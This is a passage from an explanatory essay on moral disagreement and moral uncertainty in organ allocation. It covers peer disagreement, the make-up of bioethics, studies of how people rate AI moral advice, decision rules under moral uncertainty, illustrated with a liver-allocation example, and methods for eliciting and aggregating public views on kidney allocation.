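Conciliationists think both should move towards the other's view. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are usually equally accurate, neither has a good reason to assume that the other made the mistake. Giving both views equal weight, the surgeon and the philosopher would each end up at

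(0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5.

This takes the surgeon's possible bias seriously. But a rule of always splitting the difference would have required an abolitionist surrounded by educated defenders of slavery to become much less sure that slavery was wrong. It is also hard to establish that two people are moral peers. The friends can compare past bills or use a calculator, but a surgeon and a philosopher who disagree about sickest first may well disagree about age, waiting time and lotteries too. If each counts those disagreements as the other's errors, each will find the other unreliable. If they ignore every disputed question, they have very little left to judge each other by.

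On the steadfast view, a person who has reasoned well may stay confident even when a peer disagrees. If persistent scarcity makes current illness an arbitrary basis for allocation, the philosopher can stay at 0.1 and the surgeon should move. The same view would let the abolitionist stay confident. But the philosopher and the surgeon each believe their own argument is better, so both will stand firm and at least one will be wrong.

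Neither answer works well as a general rule. It seems more sensible for each person to change their view only as far as the specific evidence of error warrants. The surgeon could ask whether they would think the same if the dying patient were at another hospital, and their confidence in sickest first might drop to 0.7. The philosopher could notice that other trained philosophers reject the argument against sickest first, and might rise to 0.3. They would still disagree, and somebody would have to decide who gets the heart.

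The surgeon might also bring in ten colleagues who agree. If all ten trained in the same department, their agreement adds much less than if they had reached the same view separately. The same applies to a whole profession.

### How much the make-up of bioethics matters

American bioethicists are unusually alike. In their episode *Emily Largent and Govind Persad*, Pierson and Gibert report that 81% of those in their survey were white and nearly two-thirds had a parent with an advanced degree. About 87% described themselves as liberal, compared with 25% of Americans, and 4% were conservative. Cost may be part of the reason, since two one-year master's programmes in bioethics charge $74,000 and $92,000.

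Pierson told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that a homogeneous field lacks the range of experience it needs and loses legitimacy. *Glocalization of bioethics* quotes a sharper complaint from the physician Paul Farmer, that bioethicists discuss organ transplantation endlessly and say little about the poor, who die early of treatable diseases.

Gregg replies that bioethicists should differ from the public, because they have more training, rely on evidence, weigh competing values and can be more objective. He thinks they should seek agreement only with a public that has heard the evidence and arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results cast doubt on his claim about objectivity. But he is right that an opinion poll can't show which view is correct. Persad similarly points out that about 10% of the public say the earth is flat, and that bioethics would not improve if the same share of bioethicists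 said so.

Persad also separates fairness to people who want to enter bioethics from the quality of the field's work. Keeping people out because they are poor is unfair even if it doesn't change what bioethicists publish. Research would be needed to find out whether a more varied field would give better advice.

The field's politics could matter on at least one question in organ allocation, whether to count personal responsibility. In Switzerland, people further to the right were more willing to do so. If Americans are similar, people in a field with so few conservatives may hear the case for that principle mostly from those who reject it. This would make agreement within the field weaker evidence for its conclusion, though it wouldn't make the conclusion wrong. Recruiting more widely would help, as would the joint research with patients and clinicians that *Bridging the Gap* recommends.

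### An AI model against "The Ethicist"

If no human group has earned general deference, an AI model may seem a promising alternative. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues tested how people rate AI moral advice. In the first experiment, people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of human participants. In the second, Scientific American reported, 900 evaluators rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the comparison covered 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

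The researchers concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The result shows that people can find a model's advice at least as good as a respected ethicist's. But the evaluators could judge whether advice was "correct" only by their own moral views, so the study has the same problem as any search for a moral expert. Evaluators who believed in treating the sickest first, for example, would probably give higher marks to advice that agreed. Appiah's popularity with readers doesn't prove that his advice is right either. AI models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, and a newer one might score higher, but that still wouldn't show that its advice was correct.

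Presentation may also affect ratings. In an earlier experiment, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher, but the human ones were written by undergraduates, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the result to writing style. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) cites evidence from healthcare that people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical advice depends on how intelligent it seems, which its voice can convey.

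A model could also win approval by predicting what people will say. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to maths questions, including the common mistake that division always makes numbers smaller. We could rely on such a system to find out what people believe, but not to get maths right. Copying an expert doesn't solve the problem, because MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts, could only approximate that ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed.

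Knowing best would not give an adviser the right to decide. McGrath warns that "authority" can mean either expertise or the right to decide, and that people confuse the two. They may assume that an ethics committee knows best because it has the power to approve or forbid research. A hospital would make the reverse mistake if it let a model rank its patients because people admired the model's advice.

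## What should a decision maker do who is unsure which moral theory is right?

Someone who doesn't defer to others must still decide what to do when unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose Dr Lund alone decides who gets a donor liver, and three patients match it. Ben would gain the most years of life, Ana is closest to death, and Chloe has waited longest. Lund knows all the relevant medical facts but isn't sure which should decide the case. Her credence is 0.40 in a theory that ranks patients by benefit, 0.35 in one that ranks them by urgency, and 0.25 in one that ranks them by waiting time. The table shows how choiceworthy each patient is on each theory, from 0 to 10.

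| Theory | Credence | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.40 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Urgency | 0.35 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Waiting time | 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) let even a single moral consideration count as a theory, although most real moral theories combine several principles. They think most of us should have doubts like Lund's about contested questions, partly because people are overconfident. In research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

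Lund is deciding only for herself. A public body that used the same rules would also need the right to impose the result on other people.

### Following the most credible theory

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory seems most credible, so Lund gives the liver to Ben. Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) argues that this rule produces consistent choices over time and doesn't require anyone to compare how much is at stake on different theories. It also argues that rival rules either need such comparisons or lead people into the moral equivalent of a money pump, which is a series of trades that each look worthwhile but leave the trader worse off.

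But Ben ranks last on two theories that together have 60% of Lund's credence. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, give a starker case. A woman is 51% confident that abortion is permissible and 49% confident that it is a wrong similar to murder, and she is sure that continuing the pregnancy is permissible. Under My Favourite Theory, she may ignore the 49%. Barry and Tomlin point out that we wouldn't ordinarily take so high a risk of doing serious wrong if we had a safe alternative.

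The answer also depends on how Lund counts theories. Suppose she realises that her benefit theory is two theories, one that counts every extra year equally and one that gives less weight to years in poor health. She has a credence of 0.20 in each, and both favour Ben. Urgency, at 0.35, is now her favourite theory, so Ana gets the liver, even though Lund is as confident as before that benefit should decide.

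Gustafsson and Torpman would treat two theories as one only if Lund were certain that she would never face a choice on which the theories disagree. These two are likely to disagree about some patient eventually. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ only in how much extra weight they give to the worse off. On Gustafsson and Torpman's principle, this person should follow utilitarianism even when all 98 versions disagree with it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that arbitrariness counts against a theory, so a bias against theories with an arbitrary element may be justified. But the person already allowed for arbitrariness when setting the credences, and those in prioritarianism still add up to 98%.

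An obvious fix is to choose the option most likely to be right, however the theories are divided up. Lund would then choose Ben again, since the probability that he is the right choice is 0.40. But she would still ignore how badly he does on the other theories, and Gustafsson and Torpman argue that this rule leads to money pumps.

Gustafsson has since turned against My Favourite Theory for a different reason. Suppose Lund is evenly split between benefit and urgency. She is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which one. She will then have to choose between a one-sided policy, worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. If she follows her favourite theory, she will choose the one-sided policy whichever theory the paper supports.

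Now suppose that benefit is in fact the correct theory. There is then a 0.6 chance that the paper will support it, so her plan is worth

(0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4,

while always choosing the compromise is worth 4. The calculation is the same if urgency is correct. Lund can therefore know before she reads the paper that her plan is worse than the compromise on both theories. This is a strong objection, because it never compares the stakes on one theory with the stakes on the other. Gustafsson argues that it also counts against other rules that avoid such comparisons.

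### Weighing credence against stakes

MacAskill and colleagues' default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option A, Lund multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory (CW) by her credence in that theory (c) and adds up the results:

EC(A) = c₁CW₁(A) + c₂CW₂(A) + … + cₙCWₙ(A)

For Chloe, this is (0.40 × 6) + (0.35 × 2) + (0.25 × 10) = 5.6. Ana gets 4.75 and Ben 4.0, so Chloe gets the liver. She ranks first only on the least credible theory, but she is a good second choice on the most credible one.

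The main argument for this rule is that people already treat factual uncertainty in much the same way. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor whose patient has one of two equally likely conditions. One drug would cure the first condition but kill a patient with the second, and another drug would do the reverse. A third drug would almost cure either condition. The doctor should obviously prescribe the third drug, even though one of the other two is certain to be better.

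It would be strange to treat moral doubts differently from factual ones, because people can't always tell which kind they have. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is sure that it's wrong to eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is one. The doubt might be factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. Someone with this doubt shouldn't have to work out which kind it is before deciding whether to eat chicken.

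A decision maker can sensibly speak of the chances that a moral theory is right, even if moral truths, unlike diagnoses, could not have been different. For example, the thousandth digit of π could not have been different, but somebody who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is 7.

Taking stakes into account doesn't always mean giving the liver to Chloe. Barry and Tomlin discuss a rule, inspired by the philosopher Jacob Ross, on which Lund would first choose a theory to act on. For each theory, she would measure the stakes as the gap between its best option and the average option, then multiply that gap by her credence in the theory. Benefit scores about 1.87, urgency 2.1 and waiting time 1.25, so she would act on urgency and give the liver to Ana. Barry and Tomlin think it's a mistake to choose a theory first. Someone who does can never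 choose an option like Jackson's third drug, which is nearly the best on every theory but the best on none.

Factual uncertainty can also affect the credences themselves. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) describe a firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious hospital patient or a supply of scarce insulin. The robot can't reliably forecast how many lives the insulin would save, so Szabo and Modgil would give utilitarianism less weight for that option only. Lund could similarly give benefit less weight for a patient whose prognosis was unclear.

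Oddly, this can give the liver to a patient who scores lower on both benefit and urgency. Suppose Lund is comparing two other patients. Dan scores 8 for benefit and 2 for urgency, while Eva scores 7 and 1. If Lund weights the theories equally for Eva, her total is 4. If Dan's prognosis is unclear and Lund cuts the weight of benefit to 0.1 for him, his total is 2.6, and Eva gets the liver. Szabo and Modgil accept results of this kind and compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. It seems better for Lund to account for her doubts about the forecast in Dan's benefit score, since they aren't doubts about whether benefit matters.

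### Theories that only rank or forbid

Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires every theory to provide a measure of how much better one option is than another, and some don't. MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a plausible example. Kant thought murder worse than lying, and lying worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask whether the first gap is bigger than the second.

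For theories like this they recommend a voting method, the Borda rule. A patient gets one point for each patient ranked below them on a theory, and Lund multiplies the points by her credence in that theory. Chloe gets

(0.40 × 1) + (0.35 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.25,

against 0.95 for Ana and 0.80 for Ben. Chloe would also win if Lund compared the patients two at a time, since theories with 60% of her credence put Chloe ahead of Ben and theories with 65% put her ahead of Ana.

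MacAskill and colleagues still reject methods based on winning such pairwise contests, because becoming more confident in a theory can then lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. This never happens with the Borda rule. In one of their examples of the problem, a military commander's credence in a theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and the recommended action changes from that theory's second choice to its third.

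But the Borda rule ignores how far apart the scores are. If Chloe's score for benefit fell from 6 to 1, the rankings would stay the same and she would still win, even though her expected choiceworthiness would drop to 3.6, below both Ana's and Ben's. For this reason, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule only for theories that rank the options without providing amounts.

The simple version also depends on how one counts the options. In one of their examples, the recommendation is to flick a switch that diverts a runaway train. If the switch can go left or right with the same effect, the recommendation changes to doing nothing. They solve this by assigning each option a size, so that dividing an option also divides its weight.

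Some theories only permit or forbid options. Suppose Lund's waiting-time theory forbids giving the liver to anyone except the person who has waited longest. Ana and Ben then tie on that theory. The usual way to handle ties is to score each patient by the number of patients ranked below them minus the number ranked above. Chloe still wins, with 0.50, but Ben (−0.15) overtakes Ana (−0.35) because she no longer gets credit for having waited longer than he has.

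Barry and Tomlin hold that even when a person is uncertain, what she may do is a separate question from what would be best. Lund might accept that Chloe is the best choice and still ask whether she may choose Ana. Barry and Tomlin propose that she evaluate whole sets of options rather than one option at a time, which they think deals better with theories that aren't purely about consequences. They admit that this makes it even harder to compare stakes across theories.

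### Lotteries, parliaments and bargains

Lund could instead draw lots to choose which theory to follow, giving each theory a chance equal to her credence in it. Ben would then have a 40% chance of getting the liver, Ana 35% and Chloe 25%, whereas the lottery that egalitarians favour would give each patient a one in three chance. Drawing lots among theories would not require Lund to compare stakes across them, and she would sometimes follow each one. But Chloe, who does best when Lund weighs all three theories together, would have the smallest chance.

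Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's "moral parliament" adds negotiation. Lund imagines 100 delegates who discuss what she should do and then vote. Of these, 40 favour benefit, 35 urgency and 25 waiting time. In the version Newberry and Ord favour, each option's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the vote. A minority therefore always has something to trade, while under majority rule two groups could agree to ignore the third. Trading works best when the delegates have many decisions to make. Those who favour benefit could vote with the others whenever the candidates would gain similar numbers of years, in return for support when one candidate would gain 20 years more than another.

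*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) explains how Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the idea of negotiation into a formula, a version of the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. Each theory has an imaginary negotiator, whose leverage is determined by Lund's credence in that theory. For each possible agreement, Lund works out how much higher each theory's score would be than if the talks failed, raises that gain to the power of her credence in the theory, and multiplies the results. She then chooses the agreement with the largest product.

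The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose every theory would then get its worst outcome, a score of 0. Ben has no gain on urgency and Ana has none on benefit, so both their products are zero. Chloe wins with

6^0.40 × 2^0.35 × 10^0.25 ≈ 4.6.

If the negotiators can also agree on a lottery, the best one gives Chloe about a 74% chance and Ana about 26%, which leaves no chance for the patient ranked first by the most credible theory. But if the credence-weighted lottery is the fallback when talks fail, it goes ahead, because with the scores in Lund's table, any change in the patients' chances that is better according to one theory is worse according to another.

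The negotiation is imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this and tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness. They also note that the result can change depending on how the decisions are grouped. For example, Lund's negotiators might reach a different result if they settled a year's livers together instead of one at a time.

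Lloyd's own proposal begins with the example of a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours charities for future generations. Many people would find it natural to divide the money 60 to 40, but Lloyd shows that maximizing expected choiceworthiness usually means giving all of it to one cause. If, under each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in the preferred cause as in the other, and h is the percentage that goes to health, the expected total good is 260 + 0.8h, which is largest when health gets everything.

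Bargaining can produce the 60–40 split, but not reliably. Suppose a lottery decides who gets all the money if the talks fail, and the health theory is risk-averse, so that a guaranteed 36% of the money is as good as a 60% chance of all of it. That risk aversion alone can leave health with less than 60%. Lloyd's property rights approach instead treats each theory as owning a share of the banker's resources in proportion to her credence in it.

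This is easier with money than with a liver, although Lloyd extends the approach to choices that can't be divided. A programme with 100 livers a year could allocate 40 by benefit, 35 by urgency and 25 by waiting time. But two patients with identical records could then get different answers in the same month, only because the programme was using a different theory when each decision was made. A credence-weighted lottery has the same problem. Unlike Lloyd's banker, who doesn't have to explain herself to a charity that gets less, Lund has to explain herself to the patients.

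### Comparing stakes across theories

A single theory's scores have meaning only relative to one another. On the urgency theory, choosing Ana over Ben matters five times as much as choosing Chloe over Ben. Scores of 30 for Ana, 6 for Chloe and 0 for Ben represent the same view as 10, 2 and 0. But if Lund uses the larger numbers, Ana's expected choiceworthiness rises to 11.75, compared with 7.0 for Chloe and 4.0 for Ben, so Ana gets the liver.

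Ana overtakes Chloe once Lund multiplies urgency's scores by a little over 1.3, so tripling them is more than enough. If Lund instead more than doubles the scores for benefit and leaves the others unchanged, Ben comes first. The choice of units can therefore put any of the three first, and nothing in the theories determines the units.

Gustafsson compares converting value between moral theories to converting between currencies. MacAskill and colleagues show that setting the exchange rate by a case on which two theories agree, such as the value of saving a life, can fail because different cases can give different rates. Suppose a drug gives anyone who takes it nine more years of life. On a simple utilitarian view, that is worth 9 whoever gets it. On one prioritarian view, the value of a life is the square root of its length, so the drug is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to a 16-year-old and √73 − √64,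 or about 0.54, to a 64-year-old. If we set the two theories' values equal for the younger patient, one prioritarian unit is worth nine utilitarian units. If we set them equal for the older patient, it is worth about 16.5.

Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. Lund's table already does this by scoring the best option 10 and the worst 0 on every theory, so her scale is one answer to the problem rather than a neutral starting point.

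Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average. The rule can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose the three patients would live equally long with the new liver, give or take a week. On the benefit theory the choice would hardly matter, but Lockhart's rule would still give 10 to the patient who gained most and 0 to the one who gained least. Equalising across all possible decisions, instead of within each one, would avoid this.

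MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures the spread of all of a theory's scores, not just the gap between the highest and lowest. To do this, Lund divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For this one decision, the standard deviations are about 4.1 for benefit, 4.3 for urgency and 4.1 for waiting time. The totals are then 1.36 for Chloe, 1.12 for Ana and 0.97 for Ben. Tripling the scores for urgency now makes no difference, because their standard deviation triples too.

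They chose variance because it gives theories with the same credence "equal say". A theory that scored all options the same would have no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's say by how far its scores are from being equal. They show that this distance corresponds to the standard deviation.

Giving theories equal say is a sensible aim if there is no fact about how their stakes compare. If there is such a fact, equalising hides it, and MacAskill and colleagues would equalise only when comparison is impossible. They think the stakes can often be compared, at least roughly. Their example is a woman who can't decide whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She could have a life with almost all of one and none of the other, or one that falls very slightly short on both. Most people would advise the balanced life, which suggests that they can compare even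 such different values when the gap is large enough.

Gustafsson's argument about the two policies also applies to variance normalisation and the Borda rule. Lund therefore has to choose between comparisons that may be arbitrary and rules that can lead her to a plan that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. The comparisons seem the lesser problem, because she can see how much her decision depends on them. Chloe remains the right choice unless urgency's stakes are more than about 1.3 times as large as the table assumes, or benefit's more than twice as large. If Lund is confident in ruling out the second possibility but not the first, her choice is between Chloe and Ana.

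### Theories with extreme stakes

Suppose Lund also has 1% credence in a theory on which passing over the patient nearest death is as bad as killing, and she reduces her other credences slightly to make room for it. If this theory puts Ana 1,000 points ahead of the others, Ana's total is about 14.7 and Chloe's is 5.5. Any lead above about 84 points on this theory would put Ana first overall. If the stakes were infinite, any credence above zero would do the same. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

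Equalising the range of scores doesn't solve the problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two theories have the same range across all possible decisions, one lie is as bad on the absolute theory as ten billion people living in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolute theory were 0.000001%. Equalising the variance reduces this effect, because the absolute theory puts every act at the top or bottom of its scale, so its scores are unusually spread out and have to shrink more.

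Brian Weatherson suspects that expected choiceworthiness lets people win moral arguments too easily, since an opponent needs to admit only a small chance of being wrong. For example, people in rich countries might have to give much of their income to the very poor just because they admit a small chance that Singer is right to demand it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the size of the chance matters. They estimate that the moral stakes are at least ten times, but perhaps less than 100 times, as high if Singer is right as if he is wrong. On those figures, someone with 10% credence in Singer's view should give, and someone with less than 1% may keep the money.

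This answers Weatherson when the stakes are finite and roughly known. It doesn't help when a theory assigns infinite stakes, because Lund would then have to cap that theory's influence or leave it out of the calculation.

### Uncertainty about the rules

My Favourite Theory selects Ben, expected choiceworthiness selects Chloe and the rule inspired by Ross selects Ana, all from the same table. Lund could reasonably be unsure which rule to use. She could look for a further rule for choosing among them, but she might be unsure about that one too.

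MacAskill and colleagues doubt that this regress goes on forever. A person could be uncertain at any given level without being uncertain at all of them, and most people struggle to understand what uncertainty at the fourth level would be. They sketch a procedure in which Lund moves up one level at a time until she reaches a rule she doesn't doubt, and then follows it. Somebody who had doubts at every level would get no answer. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that anyone who believes in rational choice faces this problem, including people who ignore moral uncertainty, because one can also doubt what makes a choice rational, and even "do whatever you see fit" is a rule that one could doubt.

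This shows that the regress is no special objection to hedging, but Lund still has to choose a rule. She can't average the rules' verdicts, because she would have to compare how much is at stake on each rule, and she hasn't solved that problem for the theories. She could more usefully check which patients still win when she changes the rule. Chloe wins under expected choiceworthiness, the Borda rule, variance normalisation and one form of bargaining. These results aren't four independent pieces of evidence, however, because all four rules favour options that do fairly well on several theories.

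### Harman's objection

Elizabeth Harman argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015) that this whole project rests on a mistake. In her view, what people should do usually depends on the true moral theory and on their beliefs about the facts, not on how likely they think each moral theory is to be true. If benefit is the correct theory, Lund should give the liver to Ben, however unsure she is of that theory. The problem of comparing stakes would have no practical importance if Harman is right.

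Harman argues that people's moral credences can't determine what they ought to do. If people ought to act on their moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it. People aren't blameworthy for doing what they ought to do given their state of mind. Anne, for example, isn't to blame for poisoning her husband if she had every reason to think that the poison was his medicine. So people who do terrible things would be blameless if they were sure that morality requires them to, which Harman thinks is false.

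In one of Harman's cases, Bob has taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter Sue. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires him to break his promise. But Bob knows that women drive as well as men, and Sue would be right to resent him for breaking it. Factual risks are different. Harman agrees that a police officer at a shooting range who thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets shouldn't shoot, because the officer would be risking a person's life.

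MacAskill and colleagues reply that "ought" has more than one sense. They imagine a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would cure the chimpanzee completely, but would save the human only with a disability that halves her welfare. Dividing it would save both, each with slightly less than half the welfare they would have in full health. The doctor is sure that she should judge the outcome by adding up welfare, but she is evenly split between the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's. Dividing the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so in one sense she certainly ought not to do it. In another sense, she plainly ought to, because either alternative carries a 50% chance of a grave wrong. Only the second sense can guide her, since she doesn't know which view is true. Barry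 and Tomlin argue similarly that telling someone to do the right thing is no help when they are asking because they don't know what it is.

MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone does not excuse a wrong act, and that Hitler would be to blame however sincere he was. They would excuse someone who had carefully considered the facts and the arguments and still couldn't tell what was right. Harman replies that believing a wrong act to be required is a failure to care enough about what makes it wrong. This is persuasive about Bob, who only has to think about his daughter, but much less so about Lund, who cares about Ana's danger, Ben's lost years and Chloe's long wait, and is unsure only how much each should count.

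Harman's objection is therefore more convincing as a criticism of where credences come from than as an argument against using them. If Lund's 0.35 credence in urgency came from working at a hospital that treats unusually sick patients, the arithmetic would still favour Chloe, but Lund would have reason to question the 0.35.

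## How can many people's moral views be combined into one rule?

Dr Lund had to combine several theories, but only her own confidence in them mattered. A national network has to write one rule for thousands of people who disagree. Researchers usually split this work into two steps. In the first, called elicitation, they ask people structured questions to infer how each person weighs competing considerations. They then merge the results into one set of weights, which is called aggregation. Both steps involve moral choices, even when those choices look technical.

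### Learning weights from choices between patients

An early attempt to combine people's moral views into a rule for allocating organs concerned kidney exchange. Many patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but isn't compatible. An exchange lets these patients swap donors, using a computer to find the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie, and the choice between them depends on software details unrelated to the patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues proposed using the public's moral views to break these ties.

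The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online tasks. First, 100 people each named four characteristics of patients that a policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The figures were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Having dependents came fourth, at 18 and 5, and the researchers kept only the top three. They admit that people answering an open question tend to name whatever comes to mind first, and that the instructions had mentioned age as an example.

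They then gave each characteristic two possible values. A patient was 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney. They picked the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old with both heavy drinking and past cancer in 6.4%. Heavy drinking counted against patients more than past cancer did.

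To turn these choices into numbers, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. Every patient i has a score pᵢ, and the chance that someone picks patient i over patient j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

In their illustration, 100 people compare three patients, a, b and c, two at a time. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. If a's score is 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The model predicts that people will pick a over b with a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.57), or about 0.64, which is close to the observed 0.63. It can't match all three results exactly, because it has only two scores to adjust.

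The scores in the real survey measure how widely people agree, not how strongly they feel. The top patient scored 1 and the runner-up, a 30-year-old who rarely drank but had had skin cancer, scored 0.236. With these scores, the model predicts that about 81% of people would choose the top patient over the runner-up. As Freedman and colleagues point out, the scores don't mean that saving the top patient is more than four times as important. If everybody thought one patient's claim was very slightly stronger than another's, they would all make the same choice, and the gap between the two scores would be enormous.

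The researchers also never asked whether saving two favoured patients is better than saving three others. Their algorithm therefore first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses the scores only to choose among the sets of swaps that reach that number.

They tested this in 20 simulations of five years each. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without the scores, all eight kinds of patient were about equally likely to find a match, but with them the top-ranked kind found one nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. Nearly all of the change affected pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB, so low-ranked patients in those pairs lost a lot while other low-ranked patients lost very little. The respondents probably didn't intend this, since blood type wasn't one of the characteristics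 they compared.

The exact scores made little difference. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same order, each kind of patient did about as well as before. But this finding applies only to breaking ties. In an allocation score that adds up urgency and benefit, a small change in the weights can change who comes first.

Freedman and colleagues wanted to show that their method could work, and didn't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They said patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should have a say in any real version.

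### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

People who take a seven-minute online survey may not know much about kidneys. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes using AI to predict what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial.

Experts also need help with these decisions. A transplant surgeon described being called at 3 a.m. after a donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney. He was half asleep, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others.

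Their approach borrows from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could measure the effect of ignorance by giving some participants more information than others and comparing their answers. To detect confusion, they could vary the number of facts about each patient, perhaps from three to nine, and see whether people rely on a fact only when given many. To reduce bias, they could leave out facts such as a patient's race and check whether other facts, such as a postcode, indirectly reveal them.

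The surgeon would still decide, but he would have a reason to reconsider if his choice differed from the output of a model of his own corrected views. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the wider use of this method "artificial improved democracy".

Correcting for ignorance is the most convincing part. The Swiss respondents had to guess at patients' survival, and there is no good reason to build wrong guesses into a rule. Confusion is harder to identify, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit. Someone who starts to care about a patient's dependents after reading nine facts may be overwhelmed, or may have noticed how the facts fit together. Deciding what counts as a bias also requires a moral judgment. Nearly everyone in their surveys agreed that race should not matter, but people disagree about whether a history of violent crime is a good reason to pass over a patient.

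Much of the disagreement might also remain after everyone's errors are corrected, as it does among well-informed philosophers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that there are several ways to combine individual models into one for a group, and that it isn't clear which is best.

### When people don't reason in weights

Many of these methods use a linear model, which is a weighted sum like an allocation score. But half of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child goes through it or two. Some gave weight to waiting time only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients live an average of five to ten years on dialysis. Two thought child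 dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A simple linear model can't represent these judgments. For example, it gives a second child exactly as much weight as the first.

Several people also ignored small differences. One put years of life first and looked at dependents only when the years were close. This rule can produce a cycle. Suppose "close" means within five years. Kim would gain 10 years and has three dependents, Leo would gain 14 and has two, and Mia would gain 18 and has one. Kim beats Leo on dependents, and Leo beats Mia on dependents, but Mia beats Kim on years because the gap between them is eight. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because scores always put patients in an order.

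Many participants said that assigning weights best described what they did, but they couldn't give precise weights. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgements, and four changed their minds during the interview. One of them first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then used it as a sign of quality of life.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people change their answers. In each of three to five sessions within two weeks, participants chose between two kidney patients 60 times. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

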